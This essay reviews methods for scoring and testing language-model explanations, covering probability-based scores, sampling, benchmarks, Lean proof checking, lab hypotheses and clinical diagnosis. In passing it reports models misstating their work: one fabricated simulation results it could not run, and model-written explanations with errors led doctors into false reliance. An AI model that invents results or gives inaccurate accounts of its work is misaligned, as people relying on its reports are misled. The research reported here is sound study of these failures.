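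IBE-Eval doesn't seem to have done better than text probability either. Holtzman and colleagues got 85.2 per cent on COPA from the raw text probabilities of the largest GPT-3 model, although the two teams may not have used the same questions. Dalal and colleagues concede that their system doesn't check facts, so an argument that a hidden spring wet the lawn could be short, coherent and free of hedges even if there were no spring.

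### Asking the model

A more direct method is to give the model the evidence and one explanation, ask whether the explanation is true, and read off the probability that the next token is "true" or "yes". When the explanation is an answer the model gave earlier, researchers call this score P(True). The scored word is the same for every explanation, so neither an explanation's length nor its number of possible wordings directly affects the score. But when a model judges its own answer, whatever led it to a false answer can also lead it to judge that answer true.

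Scores from separate questions may also be inconsistent with each other. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) checked this with 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For some items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For others, it was to decide what a medical study had found. For each label, the researchers asked whether it was true that the label applied, and then whether it was true that it did not. The probabilities of these two statements should add up to one.

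Qwen3.8-27B judged labels that the researchers supplied, not its own answers, and had to reply without reasoning first. When the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the next token, the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.29 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model in effect answered "no" to both. When it wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.12. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, the difference was 0.06, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

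A general bias towards "no" does little harm to a ranking if it lowers every explanation's score about equally. It matters more to someone using the scores as probabilities. Dividing each score by the total makes the scores add up to one, but leaves no probability for causes that aren't on the list, such as dew.

Asking the model for percentages for the whole list at once helps it keep them consistent. This is close to what Wagner and Abend recommend, because each percentage refers to the event rather than its wording. But the percentages are still sampled text, so the same model may give 70 per cent on one attempt and 80 on the next.

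Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores are logically consistent with one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models were less confident on logically easier questions 31 per cent of the time. A model would make this kind of mistake if it gave "rain or the sprinkler" a lower probability than "the sprinkler". Common ways of reducing calibration error left such mistakes unchanged.

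### Counting sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning. The fraction of answers in each group can also serve as a score for the explanation those answers give. A common way to group answers is to have a model check whether two answers imply each other. If 14 of 20 answers give the sprinkler, 4 give rain and 2 give a burst pipe, the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

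The entropy of these groups is called semantic entropy:

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree in meaning, and it is zero if they all give the same cause. Without grouping by meaning, twenty different sentences would have an entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, even if they all gave the sprinkler as the cause. Semantic entropy doesn't rank the explanations, but a high value is a sign that the top one is unreliable.

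Low semantic entropy is less informative, because the samples can share an error. If 101 independent witnesses were each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But samples from one model come from the same weights and prompt, so they share any mistake in either. Suppose a model gives the right cause in every sample for 60 per cent of questions, and the same wrong cause in every sample for each of the rest. Its majority answer is right 60 per cent of the time, however many samples one draws, and its semantic entropy is always zero.

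One remedy is to ask the model related questions instead of repeating the same one. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) scores a model's belief partly by how often the model answers neighbouring questions correctly. This could expose an isolated guess, but it requires someone to know the answers to those questions. A model could also answer many questions about lawns and groundwater correctly and still choose the hidden spring as the explanation.

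### Whether stated probabilities obey Bayes' rule

To test a model's stated probabilities, researchers ask it for a prior, for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and for a posterior. They then compare that posterior with the one they calculate from the other numbers using Bayes' rule.

In this comparison, *BASIL* (2025) tests only whether the stated numbers are consistent with each other, and does not assume that they correspond to anything inside the model.

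Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, a problem about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Their updated probabilities were close to those Bayes' rule required, about as close as people's.

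The order of the questions made a large difference, though. In nearly every session, the models put the percentage of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which implies that the doctor performed it. When Claude gave these percentages first, it put the posterior at 100 per cent in all 210 sessions. When it gave the posterior first, the median was 95 per cent, which is inconsistent with a figure of zero for nurses.

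Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tried newer models on harder problems. In their ProteinWorld test, a model uses a series of experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it has been given. The prompt contains the priors and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, so there is a correct posterior after each result. Models that had to answer without reasoning were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

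With reasoning turned on, three models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families came very close to the correct posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

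The lawn example is more like their other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, where the likelihoods aren't given. The researchers therefore compared each model's posteriors with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Models were also more consistent when the researchers asked all the questions in one conversation. The questions asked for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching a certain review score. When each event was in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. Reasoning alone may not be enough to make answers consistent, since Matta and colleagues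 found that step-by-step reasoning did not restore coherence.

Current models can therefore do the calculation when someone gives them the numbers. For the wet lawn, however, they have to supply the priors and likelihoods themselves, and a model that starts with a false belief about a hidden spring can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion about the lawn.

### What the benchmarks measure

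Salimi and colleagues gave eleven models a range of abduction tests and asked them directly for the answers. The table shows how accurately GPT-5.4, the newest of these models, chose from a list, along with the human average where there is one.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Choose which of two events links the beginning and end of a story | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | Choose the more plausible of two causes or effects | 88.0 | 92.0 |
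| DDXPlus | Rank the possible diagnoses for a patient | 79.8 | – |
| True Detective | Choose the solution to a long detective story | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR | Choose the murderer in a story with scattered clues | 60.8 | 92.1 |

On MuSR, the older GPT-4o did better, at 68.0 per cent. Model scores are close to the human level on the short tests, but long stories with scattered clues are much harder. The average human score on True Detective is misleadingly low, since the best solvers get more than 80 per cent.

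Having a list of candidates helps a great deal. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.4 placed the right diagnosis among its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked a supplied list, but only 63.0 per cent of the time when it had to name the diagnoses itself. A test that supplies the list avoids the problem of the bad lot, because its designers made sure the list included the right answer.

Results on writing explanations vary widely. GPT-5.4 found the missing premise 99.6 per cent of the time in one set of logic puzzles and 21.5 per cent of the time in another, where several answers could be reasonable but the scoring was strict. On a test of surprising everyday outcomes, a judge preferred its explanations to those written by crowd workers 84.0 per cent of the time. Such a preference is closer to a measure of loveliness than of likeliness.

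An explanation can also account for every observation and still be needlessly complicated. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models partial descriptions of an invented world and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. With real animals, for example, a simple hypothesis would be that all rodents are mammals, while a more complicated set would have separate hypotheses for rats and squirrels. To score the quality of a set, they count how many times the proof of the observations uses each hypothesis, take the average, and divide it by the average for the simplest set. In their example, the simplest set has three hypotheses used three times each, an average of 3. A set of five hypotheses used ten times in total averages 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

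GPT-5.4 and o3 explained nearly all the observations in the easier problems but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. As the problems got harder, their success at finding the simplest explanation fell faster than their success at explaining the observations. One common mistake was to offer an observation as its own explanation, which reverse scoring would also rate highly. The simplest explanation is right by design in these puzzles, but simplicity is a less reliable sign of truth elsewhere.

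Models may also choose an explanation when none of the options is good. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) used problems with a rule ("All things that were in the bag are white") and an observation ("These balls are white"). The best hypothesis in this example is that the balls were in the bag. In half of the 216 problems, neither of the two hypotheses explained the observation, so the right answer was "neither". GPT-4 never gave that answer, and its overall accuracy was 41.7 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent on matching deduction problems.

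The four models in the study are old and had no room to reason before answering. Llama 3 70B got 63.0 per cent of the "neither" problems right after seeing eight worked examples, so part of the difficulty may have been understanding the task. The models also showed belief bias, a tendency to reason worse when the content conflicts with common beliefs. GPT-4 was right on 47.0 per cent of problems whose rule fitted common beliefs and 34.8 per cent of those whose rule contradicted them, such as "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Background beliefs are a legitimate source of priors in everyday abduction, but the rule in these problems is given as true, so doubting it is a mistake.

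High scores on multiple-choice tests may not come from reasoning about the evidence. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) removed the questions and gave models only the answer choices. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still did significantly better than if they had always chosen the most common answer position. Accuracy was highest, at 58.5 per cent, on HellaSwag, in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style may have given the answer away. Wiegreffe and colleagues found accuracy close to chance when they removed the questions from MMLU, so the size of the problem depends on the test and the prompt. Before a benchmark is used to choose a scoring method, running it once without the evidence would show how much of the accuracy remains.

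The stories in ART are invented, so no fact determines what happened between the beginning and the end. The label records which explanation people found more plausible, and people often disagree about that. Zhao and colleagues cite a check of another dataset in which five annotators judged whether 1,365 explanations were plausible and failed to agree on 62 per cent of them. A model that matched such labels perfectly would predict human judgements, including wrong ones.

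### Which score comes closest to a posterior

ProteinWorld is the only one of these tests that compares a model's numbers with a known posterior, and a reasoning model given the right inputs matched that posterior almost exactly. Someone who knows how often the sprinkler runs, how often it rains and how often each leaves the street dry should therefore put those figures in the prompt and let the model calculate an answer, which will be about as accurate as the figures.

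Without such figures, it is probably best to put the evidence and all the explanations in one prompt, let the model reason, and ask for percentages that include a share for "something else". This lets the model take priors into account, which reverse scoring does not, and avoids forward scoring's direct dependence on the length or wording of each explanation. Repeating the question with the explanations in a different order would show how stable the percentages are. But none of these studies compared such percentages with how often everyday causes turn out to be the true ones, so it is safer to trust the ranking than the percentages themselves.

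The share of sampled answers that give each explanation is a reasonable second choice, especially for a base model that answers directly, since Nakkiran and colleagues found such models well calibrated on questions with known answers. For post-trained models, these shares are more likely to exaggerate the top explanation's lead. Raw text probability is the weakest guide to the posterior unless the explanations are closely matched in form and topic.

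Changing the evidence is an easy way to test any of these scores. For example, one could add to the prompt that the street is also wet, and check that rain now ranks above the sprinkler.

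## Using model outputs as hypotheses to test

Someone who treats a model's answers as proposals, in Peirce's sense, doesn't need the first one to be probably true, as long as the true explanation is among them and the tests are practical to run. How often the model is right and how often the tests are wrong determine how many answers are needed and how far to trust the ones that pass.

### The arithmetic of sampling and testing

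Suppose each answer a model gives to a hard question has a 0.05 probability of being true, independently of the others. Someone who believes the first answer will be wrong 19 times out of 20. But the probability that at least one of fifty answers is true is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), models answered each mathematics problem 10,000 times. For many problems, the correct answer appeared in only a few of the samples. Choosing the most common answer would miss it, but someone able to check every answer could find it.

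Most tests pass some false hypotheses and reject some true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a test passes 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Then 45 true hypotheses and 95 false ones pass, so only about 32 per cent of those that pass are true. If the test passed just 1 per cent of false hypotheses, that share would rise to about 83 per cent. If it instead passed every true hypothesis and still 10 per cent of the false ones, the share would rise only to about 34 per cent. When most hypotheses are false, it is usually more useful to reduce the share of false hypotheses that pass than to increase the share of true ones that do.

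The general formula is Bayes' theorem with the passed test as the evidence:

share of passed hypotheses that are true = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of all hypotheses that are true, s is the share of true ones that pass and f is the share of false ones that pass. In the table, s is always 90 per cent.

| True hypotheses before testing | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
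| 1 in 10 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| 21 in 5,000 | 4% | 7% | 28% |

The top and bottom rows use success rates from *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). The system's developers tried about ten ideas to find one that beat an existing method, and they cite another project in which roughly 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine innovations. These were research ideas, not explanations of an observation, so the rates are only a rough guide.

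A second test can make up for a weak first one. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81 per cent of the hypotheses that pass both will be true. This doesn't work if both tests make the same mistakes, as they might if the same language model judged the hypotheses twice.

The table also implies that a passing answer deserves less trust if it took many samples to get, because true answers to that question are probably rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this result for mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, the share of false passes was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which studies programming tasks and counts the harm from undetected bugs, drawing more samples soon did more harm than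 good. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts, which left the tasks where a pass was most likely to be false.

### Fifty samples may contain only a few ideas

The figure of 0.92 depends on the samples being independent. Suppose a model gives the true explanation half the time for one question in ten, and never for the other nine. Each sample still has a 0.05 probability of being true on average, but fifty samples now include a true one for only about 10 per cent of questions. For those other questions, the samples are a bad lot however many one draws. If the model proposes the true explanation only once in a thousand attempts, fifty samples will include it about 5 per cent of the time.

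Repeated samples can be very similar. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), 150 attempts at each research problem drew on only seven or eight fields. More than half of the proposed solutions were unique, but many were close variants. Their Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set, was about six. If each idea had a 0.05 probability of being true, the probability that at least one was true would be about 0.26 for six independent ideas and over 0.999 for 150.

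Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared models with working scientists. They gave 26 models the puzzle behind a recent preprint, without its authors' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose some. Models that didn't reason before answering gave hypotheses similar to one another, while those from reasoning models were about as varied as the preprint authors'. But the comparison pooled seven reasoning models, so it doesn't show that fifty samples from one of them would be as varied.

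Every model proposed that something has no effect less often than the papers' authors, who did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors proposed no effect, none of the models did. This gap matters for abduction because some apparent effects aren't real, such as a difference between two hospital wards that is due to chance. Base models didn't consistently do better than post-trained models, so post-training is probably not the main cause. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists seldom publish results that show no effect, which would be another case of reporting bias.

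Bao and colleagues tested whether improbable text signals an original hypothesis, using pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated for novelty. Perplexity and a similar length-normalised measure picked the more novel one about as often as chance would. Models asked to rate novelty did no better, and they favoured hypotheses from language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36, a preference that the scientists' ratings did not support.

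A novel idea can still fail. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study that carried out ideas from people and from models and measured the results. Ideas rated highly for novelty did not hold up. The survey also points out that rating ideas one at a time can't show whether a thousand of them follow the same few templates. Checking for that requires comparing the whole set.

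### Drawing out less typical explanations

The simplest way to get different explanations is to ask for a long list in one reply. Each entry becomes part of the text the model continues, so the model can avoid repeats more easily than in separate conversations.

A more elaborate method, verbalised sampling, asks for several answers with their probabilities and then draws from that list. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, so post-training concentrates probability on a few typical replies, and asking for a whole distribution is meant to bring back the others. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, verbalised sampling did no better than a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with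 the original verbalised-sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

In the study of research problems, telling a model to look in other fields also did little, raising the Vendi score only from about six to eight. First asking it to find an analogous problem worked better. Developers can also train models for variety. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answers on demand, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a "diverse mode" that a prompt switches on.

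All these methods still rely on what one model has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends combining different datasets, starting assumptions and search methods, so that the hypotheses don't all share the same gaps. For the wet lawn, one of the best additional sources is a person who knows what happened there, such as someone who left a leaking fish tank on the grass.

Less typical ideas are often less probable. Suppose we can test either eight explanations, each with a 0.05 probability of being true, or fifty with a 0.02 probability each, all independent. The longer list has a 0.64 probability of including a true explanation, compared with 0.34 for the shorter list. But it requires fifty tests instead of eight, and only 16 per cent of the explanations that pass the original test will be true, instead of 32 per cent. Asking for more unusual explanations therefore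 makes most sense when tests are easy to run and strict.

### When the remedy works for another reason

People often test an explanation by acting on it. If a model's output attributes a wet lawn to the sprinkler, the gardener can turn the sprinkler off and check the lawn the next morning. A dry lawn is some evidence for the sprinkler, but it may be dry because no dew formed that night.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) scored actions and explanations separately. The model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, received measurements of a program, wrote down a suspected cause of the problem, chose a change from a fixed menu and then received the result. An action succeeded if it improved the program's performance, and an explanation succeeded if the measurements changed as it implied. For example, if the explanation was that fewer cache misses (failed attempts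 to find data in the processor's fast memory) would speed up the program, the number of cache misses had to fall.

In one task, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. It saw only a few rough measurements of what the processor was doing. In the other task, it tried to improve the training of a small image classifier by changing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, and could see directly whether training was going wrong.

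| Task | Successful actions (%) | Successful explanations (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72 | 41 | +31 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60 | 90 | −30 |

The two differences are 61 points apart, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 91 points. If both compiler scores cover the same attempts, the action must have succeeded and the explanation failed in at least 31 per cent of attempts. That is more than two in five of the successful actions. On one program, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses. The program became slightly faster, but its cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else must have caused the improvement.

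The opposite happened in hyperparameter tuning. The model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of training method, but its fix didn't work, and the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Anyone who judged the diagnosis by the result of the fix would have rejected a good explanation.

Chacón Sartori concludes that how much a model can observe may determine how it fails. The experiment can't establish this, because the tasks differ in other ways too. The model had 12 possible changes to choose from in one task and 24 in the other, and there are decades of written advice on compilers. Chacón Sartori acknowledges these differences and says that two domains can show that the pattern is possible but not how common it is. The explanation score is also imperfect, since a measurement can change as predicted for another reason. A further compiler test varied how much of its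 history the model saw. Average action success rates were only 20 to 33 per cent, and it is unclear why these are so far below 72 per cent.

Whether a wrong explanation matters depends on the goal. Someone who only wants a faster program can keep the change. To find out why it became faster, they need a test for which the rival explanations predict different results, such as counting cache misses. Checking the sprinkler timer is a better test than turning the sprinkler off, because a timer that shows no watering last night would rule out the sprinkler whether or not there was dew.

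### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an unusually strict test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

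Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Suppose one such proof in a thousand is correct, and a check passes every correct proof but only one wrong proof in a million. A proof that passes has a probability of about 0.999 of being correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why a strict check can make up for a very low prior.

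*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that Lean users confirmed within a day that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He later confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines. Checking the proof also took little effort compared with finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent program checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

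Programs that check proofs can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean and similar software in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Using several independently written checkers helps, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

Lean checks only the formal version of an argument. For OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, an AI system translated the written argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking it did not confirm the written proof. Torres points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge's release avoided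 this problem because it had no written proof.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Those reports could be useful even if they were unreliable, because mathematicians could check the passages in question.

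Nobody can prove in Lean that the sprinkler ran, because a wet lawn and a dry street don't logically imply any particular cause. Even when Lean confirms that a theorem is true, it doesn't make the proof easier to understand.

### Hypotheses in the laboratory

Laboratory tests take longer and their results are harder to interpret. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on its suggestions for treating leukaemia and liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* reports a simpler test, in which GPT-4 suggested drug combinations for breast cancer. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* summarises the results of that test.

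| Hypotheses | Tested | Successful | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, known drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 | The drug reduced the survival of leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | 1 | The same |
| Co-Scientist, targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 | Drugs aimed at the target reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
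| GPT-4, breast cancer, first round | 12 | 3 | The drugs worked together better than known good combinations |
| GPT-4, breast cancer, second round | 4 | 3 | The drugs worked together better than expected from each alone |

The proposals' results are encouraging, but they aren't the models' own success rates. Specialists selected the hypotheses in the first three rows, and in the first row, cancer specialists chose five of Co-Scientist's thirty top-ranked candidates. GPT-4's improvement between rounds is hard to judge because the second round had a lower standard for success.

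A success in the table also doesn't establish that a drug is a useful treatment. The one new leukaemia drug that worked, KIRA6, was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against a non-leukaemia cell used for comparison. But two of the other three types were less sensitive to it than the comparison cell. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the experiments as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not proof that the drugs help patients.

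Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation of how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published. The system produced the hypothesis in two days and ranked it first. This is perhaps the closest of these cases to ordinary abduction, since there was an observation to explain. However, one success is little evidence of how often the top-ranked explanation is true. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the system lacks access to many negative results, so it can propose ideas that a laboratory has already tried without success.

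Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested hypotheses from another system, Kosmos, about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They checked whether the genes Kosmos named predicted the response better than random genes did, which directly estimates how easily a false hypothesis would pass.

Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis that the activity of five DNA-repair genes would predict the response of another group of genes. The correlation was −0.40 across four types of cell, and 76 per cent of random sets of five genes correlated at least as strongly. For the gene CDO1, by contrast, the correlation was 0.70 across 16 types of cell, and only 0.4 per cent of random genes correlated as strongly. A set of 12 genes for predicting the return of prostate cancer beat about 98 per cent of random sets on one measure, but 37 per cent of random sets did at least as well on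 another.

Without the random genes, all three hypotheses might have seemed convincing, because Kosmos could support each with plausible biology. But Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos, so CDO1 still needs a test on new data. The conventional 5 per cent significance threshold isn't very strict here either, because if one hypothesis in twenty is true, only about half of those that pass will be true, as the earlier table shows.

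### Diagnosis, where a wrong explanation can do harm

Doctors use a list of possible diagnoses to decide which tests to run, and models can produce good lists. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* compared five models with 15 junior doctors on 154 real cases. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got the main diagnosis right 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for the doctors. All five models gave more complete lists of alternatives than the doctors. However, the patients' information was already on file, so the study did not test how well the models or the doctors decide what to find out.

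Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request each piece of information over three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 68.1 per cent overall. On average, the models scored 66.6 per cent for their diagnoses but only 43.6 per cent for weighing the alternatives.

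Models that obtained more of the available information tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69. In the last round, the models obtained only about 26 per cent of it, down from 57 per cent earlier. They also tended to stay with their first idea. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, 212 were still wrong or incomplete at the end. This tendency varied a great deal between models, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors. Many diagnoses that were correct at first became incomplete because later rounds required an exact subtype, so the scores aren't evidence that extra information made the models worse.

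A doctor who reviews a model's answer provides a further test of it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how well this works with 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

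The doctors reviewed the system's answers much less strictly when the sources looked good. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. So when doctors saw apparent support, they gave up a right answer 65 per cent of the time, and those who were wrong adopted the system's right answer 77 per cent of the time. A test that passed 65 per cent of false hypotheses and 77 per cent of true ones would hardly separate them. Accuracy still rose because the system was usually right. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good or bad sources, so harder questions could explain part of the difference.

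The benchmark paper *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials that also give mixed results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI helped doctors, but doctors using AI did not do clearly better than AI alone. The paper also cites a finding that model-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

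### Which explanation to test first, and when to withhold one

If a test takes almost no effort and rarely passes a false hypothesis, there is little need to rank the hypotheses, because one can test them all, as with candidate proofs in Lean. Otherwise the order matters. When the tests take about the same effort, it makes sense to start with the most probable explanation. When the effort varies, it is better to start with the explanation that has the highest probability per unit of effort.

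To see why, suppose that exactly one explanation is true and that each test settles the matter for its explanation. Testing A before B costs c_A plus, if A turns out false, c_B. The expected cost is c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B, and for the opposite order it is c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A. The first is smaller when

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

The table applies this rule to the wet lawn, using the earlier posteriors with dew included and invented times for each test.

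| Cause | Probability | Test | Minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 0.325 | Read the timer's log | 2 | 0.163 |
| Rain | 0.0217 | Look up the weather record | 1 | 0.022 |
| Burst pipe | 0.0029 | Glance at the water meter | 1/6 | 0.017 |
| Dew | 0.650 | Watch the lawn before dawn | 60 | 0.011 |

Dew is the most probable cause but is tested last, after even the burst pipe. Testing in this order takes about 42 minutes on average, compared with about 61 minutes in order of probability. The rule uses the ratios between probabilities, so a model's ranking alone isn't enough, but rough percentages may be if the tests differ widely in how long they take. The rule also ignores the harm done by delay. A burst pipe can do expensive damage, which is a reason to check the meter first.

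For the scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues, willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on how probable they thought it was as on how feasible it was to test. This only suggests that probability matters more to them, because ratings of probability and feasibility don't use comparable units.

Acting on an explanation needs a different rule. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B if the diagnosis is right and does harm H if it is wrong. Treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means that

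p > H / (B + H)

If acting on a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, the diagnosis needs a probability above 80 per cent. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, 20 per cent is enough. A diagnosis with a 32 per cent chance of being correct could justify a harmless cream or another blood test, but not a toxic drug. This calculation requires a calibrated probability, which a model may not provide.

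Below that threshold, it may be better for a diagnostic system to withhold its top-ranked explanation and recommend the next test. The doctors in dermatology often gave up right answers for wrong ones that seemed well supported, and the models in the blood-cancer cases often settled on a diagnosis too early. None of these studies tried withholding the diagnosis, and doing so would also prevent some useful corrections, since the same doctors corrected far more errors than they introduced. The case for withholding is strongest when the treatment is dangerous and the test is quick.

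Researchers should also hold back an explanation that no test could distinguish from its rivals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that research systems reject such explanations automatically. If a model proposes the hidden spring as an explanation, but the villagers say the spring dries up without a trace whenever anyone digs for it, the gardener has no way to test the proposal.
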